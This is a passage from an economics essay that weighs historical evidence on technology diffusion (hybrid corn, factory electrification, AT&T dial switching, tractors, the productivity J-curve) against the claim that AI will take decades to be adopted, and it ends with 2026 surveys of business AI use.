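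Poverty, rather than profit, might explain some of this. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, concedes that poor people and poor corn went together so closely in the United States that it is hard to say which slowed the spread. The best evidence that profit mattered comes from the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were slow to switch even though they were not especially poor.

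Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied how twelve innovations spread from firm to firm in four industries. The industries were coal, iron and steel, brewing and railways, and all but one of the innovations required heavy new equipment (Stokey 2021, *Technology diffusion*). The time until half the firms had adopted an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Full adoption often took 20 years or more. Firms adopted an innovation faster when it was more profitable, and more slowly when it required a large investment relative to their assets.

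Mansfield measured profitability by dividing the payback period that firms in the industry required by the payback period they got. At a ratio of 2, the equipment pays for itself in half the time firms require. In the fitted equation, each extra point on this ratio adds 0.53 to the speed of adoption, b. For an industry with a constant of −0.57, leaving out the effect of investment size, a ratio of 2 gives a speed of 0.49, and adoption climbs from 10% to 90% in nine years. A ratio of 3 gives a speed of 1.02, and the same climb takes 4.3 years.

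The same arithmetic works for claims handlers. Suppose the full system from the previous section ($1,765,000 to install and $242,840 a year to run) does the whole job of handlers who each cost $80,000 a year, and insurers want their money back within three years.

- If the typical insurer has ten handlers, payback takes a little over three years and few insurers would buy the system.
- If it has 20, payback takes 1.3 years, the ratio is 2.3, and the climb takes just under seven years.
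- If it has 100, payback takes under three months, the ratio is 13, and the equation gives a climb of about eight months.

The last figure isn't credible, because twelve innovations in mid-century heavy industry can't show what happens when an investment pays off that quickly. Presumably some other limit, such as a regulator or a shortage of engineers, would slow adoption. But the finding that more profitable technologies spread faster matters for step 1 of the sample argument. "Better and more cheaply than people" is a statement about profitability, so anyone who grants the antecedent has already put AI among the technologies that spread faster than average.

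### When the clock starts

The time Iowa took to adopt hybrid corn depends on when the count starts. Adoption reached 90% in 1940. That was 32 years after the geneticist George Shull proposed the method in 1908, and 22 years after Donald Jones worked out, in 1918, a way of producing the seed cheaply enough to sell. It was seven years after experiment stations in Iowa and Indiana first distributed their hybrids in commercial quantities in 1933, and about four years after Iowa passed the 10% mark in about 1936.

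All four answers are correct, but we can learn much about farmers only from the last two. Henry Wallace, who later founded the first company devoted to hybrid seed, wrote in 1925 that nobody had any for sale, so the delay up to then can hardly be blamed on farmers. Supply also explains much of Alabama's twelve-year lag behind Iowa, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality and good ones reached the South only in the mid-1940s.

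That last detail gives the objection some support. An invention that needs a new version for every place will spread slowly even if all its users are eager to adopt it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI developers to face a similar problem in each sector. The comparison fails if a single system can learn the work wherever someone installs it.

Diesel locomotives are a harder case for defenders of step 1. Engineers invented them in 1912, and American railways first used them in 1925. Diesels made up about 10% of locomotives in 1945 and almost 90% in 1955, which is a speed of about 0.44. Extending the curve backwards at that speed puts their share at 1% in about 1940, so the curve leaves out most of the years between their invention and their widespread use.

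Unlike early hybrid seed, which was expensive and impractical, the diesel locomotive was more efficient than steam from the beginning, according to Stokey. It used fuel better, ran faster, and needed fewer stops and less maintenance. Yet its share took off only some twenty years after its first use. Stokey finds the slow start puzzling and wonders whether railways put off the expense during the Depression and the war. Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994), in *Competitive Diffusion*, argue that existing investment in steam cannot alone explain the delay, and that firms also find it costly to learn what other firms know. It is uncertain whether the diesel was also cheaper throughout, counting the purchase price, because the data needed to check are missing.

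Even a single study can mix starting points. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo from the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries. It dates electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype and fourth-generation mobile networks (4G) from their commercial launch in Norway in 2009. The average lag is 37 years for electric cars and two years for 4G, partly because the first is measured from a prototype and the second from a commercial launch. Electric cars were also on American roads around 1900, and counting from then would make their lag more than a century.

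Someone could measure AI's spread from 1956, when researchers named the field, from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer design, or from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The starting point in step 1 is instead the date when AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply than people.

### Adopters and use

Almost no farmers planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time they tried it. Most sowed a small part of their land, watched the results, and planted more the next year, so the share of farmers who had tried hybrids was well above the share of corn acreage planted with them. Mansfield had no figures for output, so he counted firms. He included only the larger ones, and counted a railway with one diesel locomotive the same as a railway with a hundred.

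The two-year lag for 4G is based on an even looser measure. The underlying figures count people who live within reach of a 4G network, and a phone company can cover a whole city before anyone there buys a 4G phone.

Step 1 is about the share of work that organisations hand over. An insurer that lets AI draft its letters has adopted AI but has given it hardly any of the claims handler's job. The formula 4.4/b may not apply to this kind of measure. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies don't follow the logistic curve when the measure includes how intensively adopters use them. The measured time can be longer still if it runs until productivity rises. Paul David's figure of nearly forty years for electrification is measured this way, and productivity need not rise as soon as factories install the motors.

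### Arriving in a country and spreading inside it

The best-known long average comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted them, on average, 45 years after their invention. People have this sort of number in mind when they say that technologies take decades, but it measures the delay between invention and adoption, which is quite different from the climb in Iowa.

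Comin and Hobijn estimated when each technology arrived in each country. Records of first use are patchy, so they inferred the date from the shape of the later data. Use grows very fast just after a technology arrives and then settles into steadier growth, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply when another's has straightened out probably started later. Using the American data as a pattern, they dated the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Counting from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lag was 25 years in the United States and 171 in Nigeria.

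An average over such cases mostly reflects how long technologies took to reach countries far from where they began. The United States and Britain adopted them much earlier than the other countries. If organisations hand most jobs to AI, they will presumably do so first in the leading countries, where the 45-year figure is least relevant.

The estimates are also rough. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, the average is 47 years, the median 35 and the standard deviation 39. The averages leave out nearly a third of the country-and-technology pairs because their estimates implausibly dated a technology's adoption to more than ten years before its invention.

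The decline in adoption lags is clearer than their average length. For a technology invented ten years later, the lag between invention and a country's adoption was about 4.3 years shorter, and this held both before and after 1950. Ships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Comin and Hobijn point out that the trend can't go on forever, since lags would eventually fall below zero.

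A technology can arrive in a country quickly and still not be used heavily. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured arrival and intensity of use separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. An earlier draft of the paper explains the method. The curve of a technology's use over time has much the same shape in every country, but its horizontal position shows when the technology arrived and its vertical position shows how intensively the country uses it. Over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in arrival times but fell further behind in intensity. Stokey suggests that poor countries may contain some firms that adopt modern methods after a delay and others that never do.

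This is better evidence for the objection than the 45-year average. Even if most insurers in a country had access to a capable AI system within a year of its release, a large minority could still be handling claims by hand decades later. However, the gap in intensity is between rich and poor countries, and wages explain some of it, because a machine that replaces labour saves less money where wages are low.

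Combining data from different places makes a technology's spread look slow even when it was quick in each place. Hybrid corn reached 10% of its ceiling (its long-run share of corn acreage) in Iowa in 1936, and 90% of its ceiling in Alabama in about 1956. The spread from 10% to 90% took about 20 years across the two states, though it took no more than nine years in either one. A national figure for AI that combines software firms, hospitals and building sites will make adoption look slow in the same way.

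### Picking the comparison class

Even with one definition of the lag, someone still has to decide which past technologies AI resembles. The lags in the table come from Fink and colleagues. The last column applies their fitted trend line, in which the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented.

| Technology | Clock starts | Average lag (years) | Trend line gives (years) |
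| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 73 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 18 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 13 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | 10 |

The line predicts a lag of eight years for a technology that appeared in 2022, but that estimate is too unreliable to depend on. The line's prediction for solar power is off by nearly forty years, and it overestimates the lag for 4G almost fivefold. Year of invention accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in lags.

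Calling AI a general-purpose technology doesn't narrow the range of lags either. Electricity, personal computers and the internet all fit that description, and their lags are 49, 14 and six years. People can choose whichever example matches the speed of adoption they already expect.

It is better to choose a comparison by the features that seem to have governed how fast technologies spread. In the recent rows, technologies that had to replace large, long-lived equipment spread slowly, and those that carried information spread quickly. AI that settles insurance claims needs data centres but no new equipment on the insurer's premises. AI that lays bricks needs a robot on every site, so solar power is probably a fairer comparison for it. "Most jobs" covers both kinds of work, so any single comparison class will be wrong for some of those jobs.

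### From "decades then" to "decades now"

These studies allow a rough test of the previous section's closing claim, that organisations will hand AI most jobs within ten years of its proving itself in fair trials. On a logistic curve with speed b, going from 1% to 50% of the ceiling takes 4.6/b years. Doing it in ten years requires a speed of at least 0.46, which 19 of Griliches's 31 states reached. Tennessee, the slowest, would have needed between 13 and 14 years. (Griliches fitted the curves to the range from 5 to 95% of the ceiling, so the part below 5% is an extrapolation.) Mansfield's results are similar, with an average of 7.8 years for half the firms to adopt an innovation and 15 years for the slowest of the twelve.

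A forty-year climb to the halfway mark would require a speed of about 0.12, roughly a third of Tennessee's. None of Griliches's states was nearly that slow, and even the slowest of Mansfield's innovations reached half the firms in well under forty years. Most of the delay in the historical record came before the curve began to rise, while the technology was still poor, expensive or unavailable locally. Step 1 assumes that this period is over. Past technologies did take decades to spread, counting from their invention, but that gives little reason to expect AI to take decades once it has become better and cheaper.

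The comparison with AI has limits. Hybrid seed was about as easy to adopt as a technology can be, because a farmer could try it on just a few rows. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI has to reorganise itself. Mansfield's innovations are closer, since they required heavy investment, but a brewery could install a new machine without changing much else. Both studies also chose technologies that succeeded. All twelve of Mansfield's innovations eventually reached every firm in the sample, so they cannot show how often a profitable technology stops spreading partway.

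Defenders of step 1 could also misuse the link between profit and adoption. Griliches predicted that wherever farmers seemed to have ignored profit, a closer look would show the change was less profitable than it appeared. Someone who treats every delay as proof that AI wasn't yet worth adopting has again made step 1 true by definition. Mansfield's method guards against this by taking the payback period from firms' own reports and then checking how fast they moved.

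The fitted speeds may not hold for AI. Looking back on the corn study, Griliches was not entirely happy with a curve that depended only on time, and considered a model in which adoption depended directly on profitability, rising quality and falling price. If AI is quickly getting better and cheaper, a curve fitted to the years when it was weak and expensive would underestimate how fast organisations adopt it later.

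On this evidence, going from proven worth to half of the work seems more likely to take five to fifteen years than forty, at least in the leading economies and for work that needs no new machinery. The spread of the diesel locomotive suggests it could take longer than fifteen. Someone who expects forty years needs to name a cause of delay that a large, proven saving would not overcome.

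## Finding out why past adoption was slow

Electric motors spread through American factories about as slowly as the objection requires. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), they supplied under 5% of the horsepower that drove machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. If the ceiling was 100%, the last three figures fit a logistic curve with a speed of about 0.12 per year, so the climb from 10% to 90% took about 37 years. Farmers in Tennessee, the slowest of the states that Griliches studied, adopted hybrid corn nearly three times as fast.

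Whether the factories' delay in adopting motors helps the objection depends on why they waited. If their owners passed up large savings for decades because rebuilding was so much trouble, insurers might do the same with AI that can handle claims. If motors saved them almost nothing, the owners weren't slow, and their example has little bearing on a machine that is much better and cheaper than what it replaces.

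### Motors in factories built for steam

Paul David made electrification the standard example of slow adoption. In the late 1980s, economists were puzzling over Nobel laureate Robert Solow's remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990) replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, which generate electric current. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899.

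In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of each ceiling. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

The first owners to buy large electric motors put them where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In textile mills, one motor might drive more than a thousand looms. Small workshops often saved money this way, because small steam engines wasted fuel, but steam was usually still cheaper for large plants.

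In the 1890s some factories went further and divided the shafting into short sections, each with its own motor, so that they could shut down one department while the others ran. Devine reports that this "group drive" typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so a factory that spent $100,000 a year would have saved about $750 at most. Few owners scrapped a working steam engine to save so little.

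The large gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Unit drive saved a little more energy than group drive, but it usually cost somewhat more to install because the motors together needed five to seven times the capacity. It was worthwhile because it got rid of the shafts. Owners could now arrange machines in the order of the work. Cranes could travel overhead where belts had been in the way, skylights let in daylight, and the air held less greasy dust. Operators could hold a machine at a steady speed, and a growing firm could add a new wing without stopping production to rehang the shafting.

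In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that the change often raised output by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. At 25% more output, wages and floor space cost a fifth less per item. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts. Reports like these came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so the average factory probably gained less. Still, the gap between less than 1% and roughly 20% explains a lot about the timing.

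Even so, most factories did not get unit drive until after the First World War. Toolmakers still built most of their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products. Engineers were still arguing about group drive and unit drive in 1926. Electricity was also hard to buy. In 1909 factories still generated their own current for 64% of their motor capacity, and by 1919 utilities supplied more than half.

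Old factories also still worked. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". To use invented figures, suppose an item from a new electric factory costs $90, with $65 going on wages, materials and power and $25 on the plant. An item from a steam factory costs $100, split into $80 and $20. Anyone building from scratch would choose electricity. But the owner of a steam factory has already paid for the plant and can't get that money back, so making another item there costs only $80, compared with $90 in a new electric factory. The owner sensibly keeps using steam until the plant wears out or electricity's cost advantage grows enough to justify replacing it. A few older plants were still using motors to turn long shafts in the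 1960s.

This cause of delay applies to buildings and machines, which a firm pays for once. It applies much less to staff, because the firm has to pay them every month.

Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose abruptly in the 1920s. For about three decades before that, output per unit of labour and capital combined had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright also found that output per unit of capital rose more in industries that had electrified more.

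But David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification and higher wages together. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly industrial wage, relative to the general price level, was 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers had more reason to save labour and to keep good workers. So the time managers needed to learn what motors were for can't explain all of the forty years between Edison's power station and the boom. Part of the delay was a wait for cheap current, and part was a wait for expensive labour.

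In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say inertia was not the only cause of the delay, because factory owners found that electrification brought no substantial efficiency gains until they redesigned the whole layout. They are right, but this makes the early decades poor evidence for their conclusion. Until about 1900 most owners were turning down a very small saving, whereas step 1 of the sample argument concerns AI with a large advantage. The years from 1900 to 1929 are better evidence, because an owner who could rebuild then stood to gain a lot, and the changeover still took most of three decades.

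### Sixty years of installing telephone switches

AT&T ran most of the American telephone network for about a century, and by the 1920s it was the country's largest employer. More than half of its workers were operators, mostly young women, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross studied the company in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021) because the usual explanations for slow adoption don't fit it. AT&T had plenty of capital and skilled managers, knew the technology well, and made its own equipment.

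| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1889 | Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invents an automatic switch |
| 1904 | AT&T engineers study automatic exchanges that rival companies run in Chicago, Dayton and other cities |
| 1917 | AT&T advises its regional companies to use automatic switching in large cities |
| 1919 | AT&T's first dial telephones go into service in Norfolk, Virginia |
| 1930 | 32% of AT&T's system is on dial |
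| 1940 | 60% is on dial |
| 1978 | The last manual exchange closes, on Santa Catalina Island in California |

The economist Michael Webb told 80,000 Hours that a monopoly that could do what it wanted took 90 years to get "from the invention of full automation to the full adoption of it". His dates are about right, but "full automation" overstates what the 1889 machine could do. In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found that automatic equipment brought no real savings and no better service than operators did. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, the machines didn't match operators on speed and errors until about 1917, and even then AT&T expected savings only in large cities.

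Part of the delay came from how much else depended on the operators. They wrote the tickets that AT&T used for billing, and helped callers who didn't know a number or had trouble with the line. AT&T eventually gave those tasks to other workers. A harder problem was that it had designed the whole service on the assumption that callers would speak to an operator. In large cities, people asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits. They couldn't enter a name on a dial that had only numbers, so AT&T printed letters beside the digits, and callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange.

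The company also needed new handsets and directories, and sometimes new buildings. It used newspapers, radio and short films at the cinema to teach people how to dial. Regulators had to approve any price change, and managers at the regional companies doubted that the machines would be reliable or save money. When a small city switched to dial, the number of operators there fell by nearly half and total telephone employment fell by about 30%, while the number of clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers rose.

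Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show how such connections can block a machine that works. Each activity in the business, such as billing, combines a task of its own with a task that every activity shares, in this case switching. Suppose an activity costs 1 unit before any savings. A machine that takes over either task saves 0.15. Using the same method for both tasks, whether by hand or by machine, saves 0.20, because the two then fit together. (The model leaves the savings open, so these figures are only an illustration.)

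| What the firm automates | Cost of each activity |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 |
| Switching only | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 |
| Switching and all the other tasks | 1 − 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.50 |

The machine does the switching more cheaply than an operator, but if a firm installs it and changes nothing else, its costs rise from 0.80 to 0.85. This happens whenever a good fit saves more than the machine does. Automating everything lowers costs to 0.50 but requires new equipment for every activity. If that equipment is too expensive, it is sensible for the firm not to automate at all.

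None of this explains why AT&T needed almost sixty more years after Norfolk, when it already knew how to convert an exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross think the Depression and the Second World War were too short to explain the delay. Their main explanation is city size. By 1940 AT&T had brought dial service to at least part of 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample. The share was 79% for cities ranked 51 to 100, 31% for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest.

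Large cities gained more from automation because a network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 2 million for 2,000 subscribers and just over 1 billion for 45,000. As a city grew, operators had to learn more exchange names and each call passed through more operators, so the cost of manual service rose faster than the number of customers. In the model, the saving from automation is proportional to the number of possible connections, so it is about 500 times as large for a network about 22 times the size. That surely exaggerates the difference, since most pairs of subscribers never call each other, but it fits the order in which AT&T converted its exchanges. Webb pointed out that a rural exchange might employ a single operator, and replacing her still meant buying the equipment. Catalina had about 2,000 inhabitants when its exchange was converted.

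So the last decades of the 90 years are weak evidence that organisations resist a better machine, because for a long time the machine wasn't cheaper in the places that hadn't adopted it.

The first thirty years are harder to interpret. Smaller companies were already running the switch in Chicago and Dayton by 1904, which is odd if it was simply not good enough. Some of them valued it for rural exchanges, where staffing a switchboard through the night was difficult. They may have put up with worse equipment, or found the switch easier to adopt because they had less of a system built around operators. In the second case, AT&T's own organisation would have caused some of the delay.

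Monopoly may also have affected the pace. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation gave AT&T a reason to invest in machinery, because the company could use the expense to justify higher prices. They also note that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison doesn't show how fast competing firms would have moved. Insurers do compete, so one that kept a costly claims department could lose customers to one that didn't.

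### Tractors and the price of farm labour

American farmers took more than fifty years to replace horses and mules with tractors. Economists used to treat this as a clear case of friction, where something such as ignorance, habit or lack of credit stops people from adopting a technology that would already be profitable. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) tested that view with a standard model of economic growth that contains no friction. Farmers in the model use whichever method is more profitable at the time, and between 1910 and 1960 they switch to tractors about as slowly as real farmers did.

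Farmers adopted tractors slowly partly because tractors kept improving, so the one a farmer declined in 1915 was worse than the one on sale in 1940. Wages mattered more, because working with horses took a lot of labour and became relatively unprofitable only once that labour was expensive. An earlier version of *Frictionless technology diffusion* adds the prices of horses and mules as a third influence.

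On a hypothetical farm, horses cost $150 a year to keep and need 1,000 hours of a worker's time. A tractor costs $300 a year, including the purchase, and needs 500 hours.

| Hourly wage | Yearly cost with horses | Yearly cost with a tractor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.20 | $350 | $400 |
| $0.30 | $450 | $450 |
| $0.40 | $550 | $500 |

A farmer who kept horses when wages were 20 cents and bought a tractor when they reached 40 cents was not delayed by an obstacle or a mistake. If wages took thirty years to double, the farmer waited up to thirty years. A better tractor would shorten the wait, since a model that needed only 400 hours of labor would break even at 25 cents instead of 30.

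Daniel Gross, who also studied AT&T, explains in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that early tractors could do only some kinds of field work, for some crops. Farmers adopted them quickly for those uses, though an average over all farms hides this. Adoption spread to other kinds of farming only when engineers had made tractors more versatile. A farm that still kept horses may have needed them for work that no tractor could yet do.

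Manuelli and Seshadri show that friction isn't needed to explain the slow spread of tractors. They don't rule it out, since a shortage of credit could have produced a similar curve. But their result does mean that we can't infer friction from the length of a delay alone. If prices take fifty years to change, we would expect a fifty-year lag even from farmers who respond to them promptly.

### The productivity J-curve

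Economists often judge whether a technology has arrived by looking at productivity, as David did with electricity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain why this can mislead. A general-purpose technology requires complementary investment, most of it in intangibles such as new processes and skills, which national statistics record badly. While firms are making this investment, statisticians count the workers but miss much of what they are building, so productivity growth looks too low. Later, firms use these unrecorded assets to produce more, and productivity growth looks too high. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

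An insurer with 100 claims handlers shows the mechanism. Each of them settles 1,000 claims a year.

1. In years 1 and 2, the insurer takes 20 handlers off claims. They write down the office's unwritten rules, tidy its records and test an AI system on old cases. The other 80 settle 80,000 claims.
2. A statistician divides 80,000 claims by 100 workers and reports that productivity has fallen by 20%.
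3. Suppose the work of the 20 is worth as much as the 20,000 claims they would have settled. Total output is then still worth 100,000 claims a year, and productivity hasn't changed.
4. In year 3, all 100 go back to claims and, with the new system, settle 130,000. The statistician reports 1,300 claims per worker.
5. Some of the increase is the return on two years of preparation, which cost the equivalent of 40,000 claims. If using and wearing out that asset costs 25% of its value each year, 10,000 claims should come off the total, which leaves 1,200 per worker.

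| Year | Claims settled | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 80,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 80,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 130,000 | 1,300 | 1,200 |

Between years 2 and 3, measured productivity jumps by more than 60%, while the real improvement is 20%.

The effect can be large. In their 2018 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected American productivity for intangible investment related to research, software and computer hardware. Their corrected level was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. This implies that official figures understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period. Software accounted for much of the effect. They found a small but growing effect for AI.

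Flat productivity is weak evidence that firms aren't adopting AI. In years 1 and 2, the insurer had a fifth of its staff working on adopting AI, but its productivity figures made it look as if the technology was doing harm.

The J-curve also gives the objection some support, because the insurer couldn't skip the two years of preparation. A dip also doesn't guarantee a later rise. If the 20 handlers had spent their time on a system that never worked, measured productivity would have fallen by the same amount. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) similarly thinks the changes needed to complement computers usually take decades, and he warns that firms can spend heavily on approaches that fail.

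It is also easy to mistake a fall and later rise in productivity for a J-curve, in which firms prepare for a technology before they benefit from it. In Devine's tables, output per unit of capital in American manufacturing fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years. Electricity can't be the main reason for the fall, because more than half of it had happened by 1899, when electric motors drove under 5% of machinery.

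### Sorting delays by cause

A simple way to begin explaining a delay is to ask whether a newcomer with no old buildings, equipment or customers would have chosen the new machine at the time. If not, the machine wasn't yet better and cheaper. Someone starting a farm in 1915 might well have bought horses, because labour was cheap and tractors were limited.

If a newcomer would have chosen the machine but established firms didn't, the reason for the delay depends on whether those firms could have adopted it in stages, with each stage paying for itself. If they could, the delay was due to building complements, such as power stations, machine tools and trained staff, which takes time and money but goes faster when more people work on it. If a partial change would have left the firm worse off, as in the telephone model, the delay was due to interdependence. Extra money then helps less, because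 somebody has to redesign the parts to work together and coordinate the changes.

The main delays sort roughly as follows.

| Delay | Main cause | Does it count against step 1? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory motors, 1883 to about 1900 | The motor saved very little in a factory laid out for steam, and current was expensive | Mostly no |
| Factory motors, about 1900 to 1929 | Building complements, and old plants that still worked | Yes, though current was getting cheaper and wages were rising |
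| AT&T, 1889 to 1917 | The switch was no better than an operator, and the business depended on operators | Partly |
| AT&T in large cities, 1917 to 1940 | Building complements, one exchange at a time | Yes |
| AT&T in small towns, up to 1978 | The switch wasn't cheaper there | No |
| Tractors, 1910 to 1960 | Tractors were still improving, and farm wages were low | No, if Manuelli and Seshadri are right |

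The delays marked "no" can't count against step 1, because its condition, a better and cheaper machine, hadn't yet been met. A farmer who kept horses while they were still cheaper is not a counterexample. Such cases are still relevant to when the condition will be met. Someone who thinks AI will take thirty years to become cheaper than a claims handler can point to tractors, but they are then making a forecast about AI and its price, not about how slowly insurers act.

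Slow adoption can itself keep a machine expensive, which complicates the sorting. Large steam turbines made electricity much cheaper, but only utilities that already had enough customers could justify them. If every factory had waited for cheap electricity, it would have come later. Narayanan and Kapoor's feedback loop between building applications and spreading them works in the same way. It could delay AI becoming better and cheaper, but it gives organisations no reason to hold back once that has happened.

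These verdicts need evidence other than the delay itself, or step 1 becomes true by definition again. There is some for AT&T, because its engineers compared the speed, accuracy and cost of switches and operators before the company adopted the switches. For factory motors, there are coal bills and reports of output. Without records like these, nobody knows which cause delayed adoption.

How much delay is left depends on what "cheaper" includes. In the model of the telephone business, the switch was cheaper than an operator at the task but still not worth installing on its own. If step 1 compares only the cost of performing tasks, interdependence and the expense of complements are both full objections to step 1. If the comparison also includes the cost of set-up and disruption, as the condition proposed earlier for AI did, expense can no longer explain a delay, but the time needed to do the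 work still can. Even if AT&T had known exactly how much it would save by converting every large city, it would still have had to wire the exchanges and teach millions of people to dial.

On that stricter reading, electric motors and city telephone exchanges still support a delay of roughly twenty to thirty years. That is well short of a century, but longer than the five to fifteen years suggested by hybrid corn and Mansfield's innovations. The estimate is probably high, because electricity was still getting cheaper for much of that time. It would apply to claims handling only if the work were as tightly connected to the rest of an insurer as switching was to the rest of AT&T, and if the people and software rebuilding the insurer worked about as slowly as the engineers who rewired the exchanges.

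## Measuring how far AI has spread

Surveys from 2026 put the share of businesses using AI anywhere from 25% to 86%, because they asked different firms about different things. An objector who argues that firms are slow to adopt AI and a defender of step 1 who argues that they are fast can therefore both quote a survey accurately in support.

### Counting firms

The low figure comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that the Bureau sends the survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers about once every twelve weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the results rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% a year later.

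Other counts cover narrower groups. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to ask senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. Ramp, a company that handles other firms' spending, checks which of its customers pay an AI company instead of surveying them. This misses free tools and AI built into other software, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The 86% figure comes from The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), which describes a poll of 2,473 people who had been through a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses.

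| Who is counted | What counts as using AI | Share | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US firms with employees | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 |
| Ramp's customers | Paying an AI company | Over 50% | September 2026 |
| Firms in four countries | Using AI at present | 69% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Owners from the Goldman Sachs programme | Using AI at all | 86% | August 2026 |

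Only 15% of the Goldman Sachs owners had fully built AI into their core operations.

Small changes in a survey's wording can affect its results as much as the choice of firms. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". An insurer whose staff drafted letters with a chatbot could fairly have answered no. The Bureau then changed the phrase to "any of its business functions". Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes was around 12% in September 2025 and around 30% by February 2026. Some of that rise was real, because use was growing anyway, but most of it came from the new wording, so joining the two series would greatly overstate the growth in use.

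The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, when an executive order required it to ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. The overall figure fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

Firm size explains less of the disagreement between adoption estimates than it might seem to. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure for the end of 2025, 18% of firms, with a figure of 78% from a November 2025 survey of senior business leaders. The survey figure is weighted by employment, so a firm with 1,000 workers counts a hundred times as much as a firm with ten. TechInformed reconciles the two figures by noting that large employers adopt earlier, and that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but employ only 26.6% of workers.

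The arithmetic doesn't work out, though. Suppose 18% of those small firms use AI. Then even if every larger firm uses it, the weighted figure is only just 78%:

0.266 × 18% + 0.734 × 100% ≈ 78%

The Census survey found much lower use. As late as October 2026, only about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights the survey responses by employment and gets 32%. Weighting by size therefore explains the increase from 18% to 32%, and the rest of the gap must come from who answers and what they count as use. A finance director may count every trial in the company, while the person who fills in the Census form may know only about their own office.

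### Counting hours

None of these figures measures intensity of use. The best evidence on that comes from a survey of about 5,000 working-age Americans that three economists run every quarter. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, report that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for their job in the second quarter of 2026, up from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives three further measures from the same survey:

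| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which it helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

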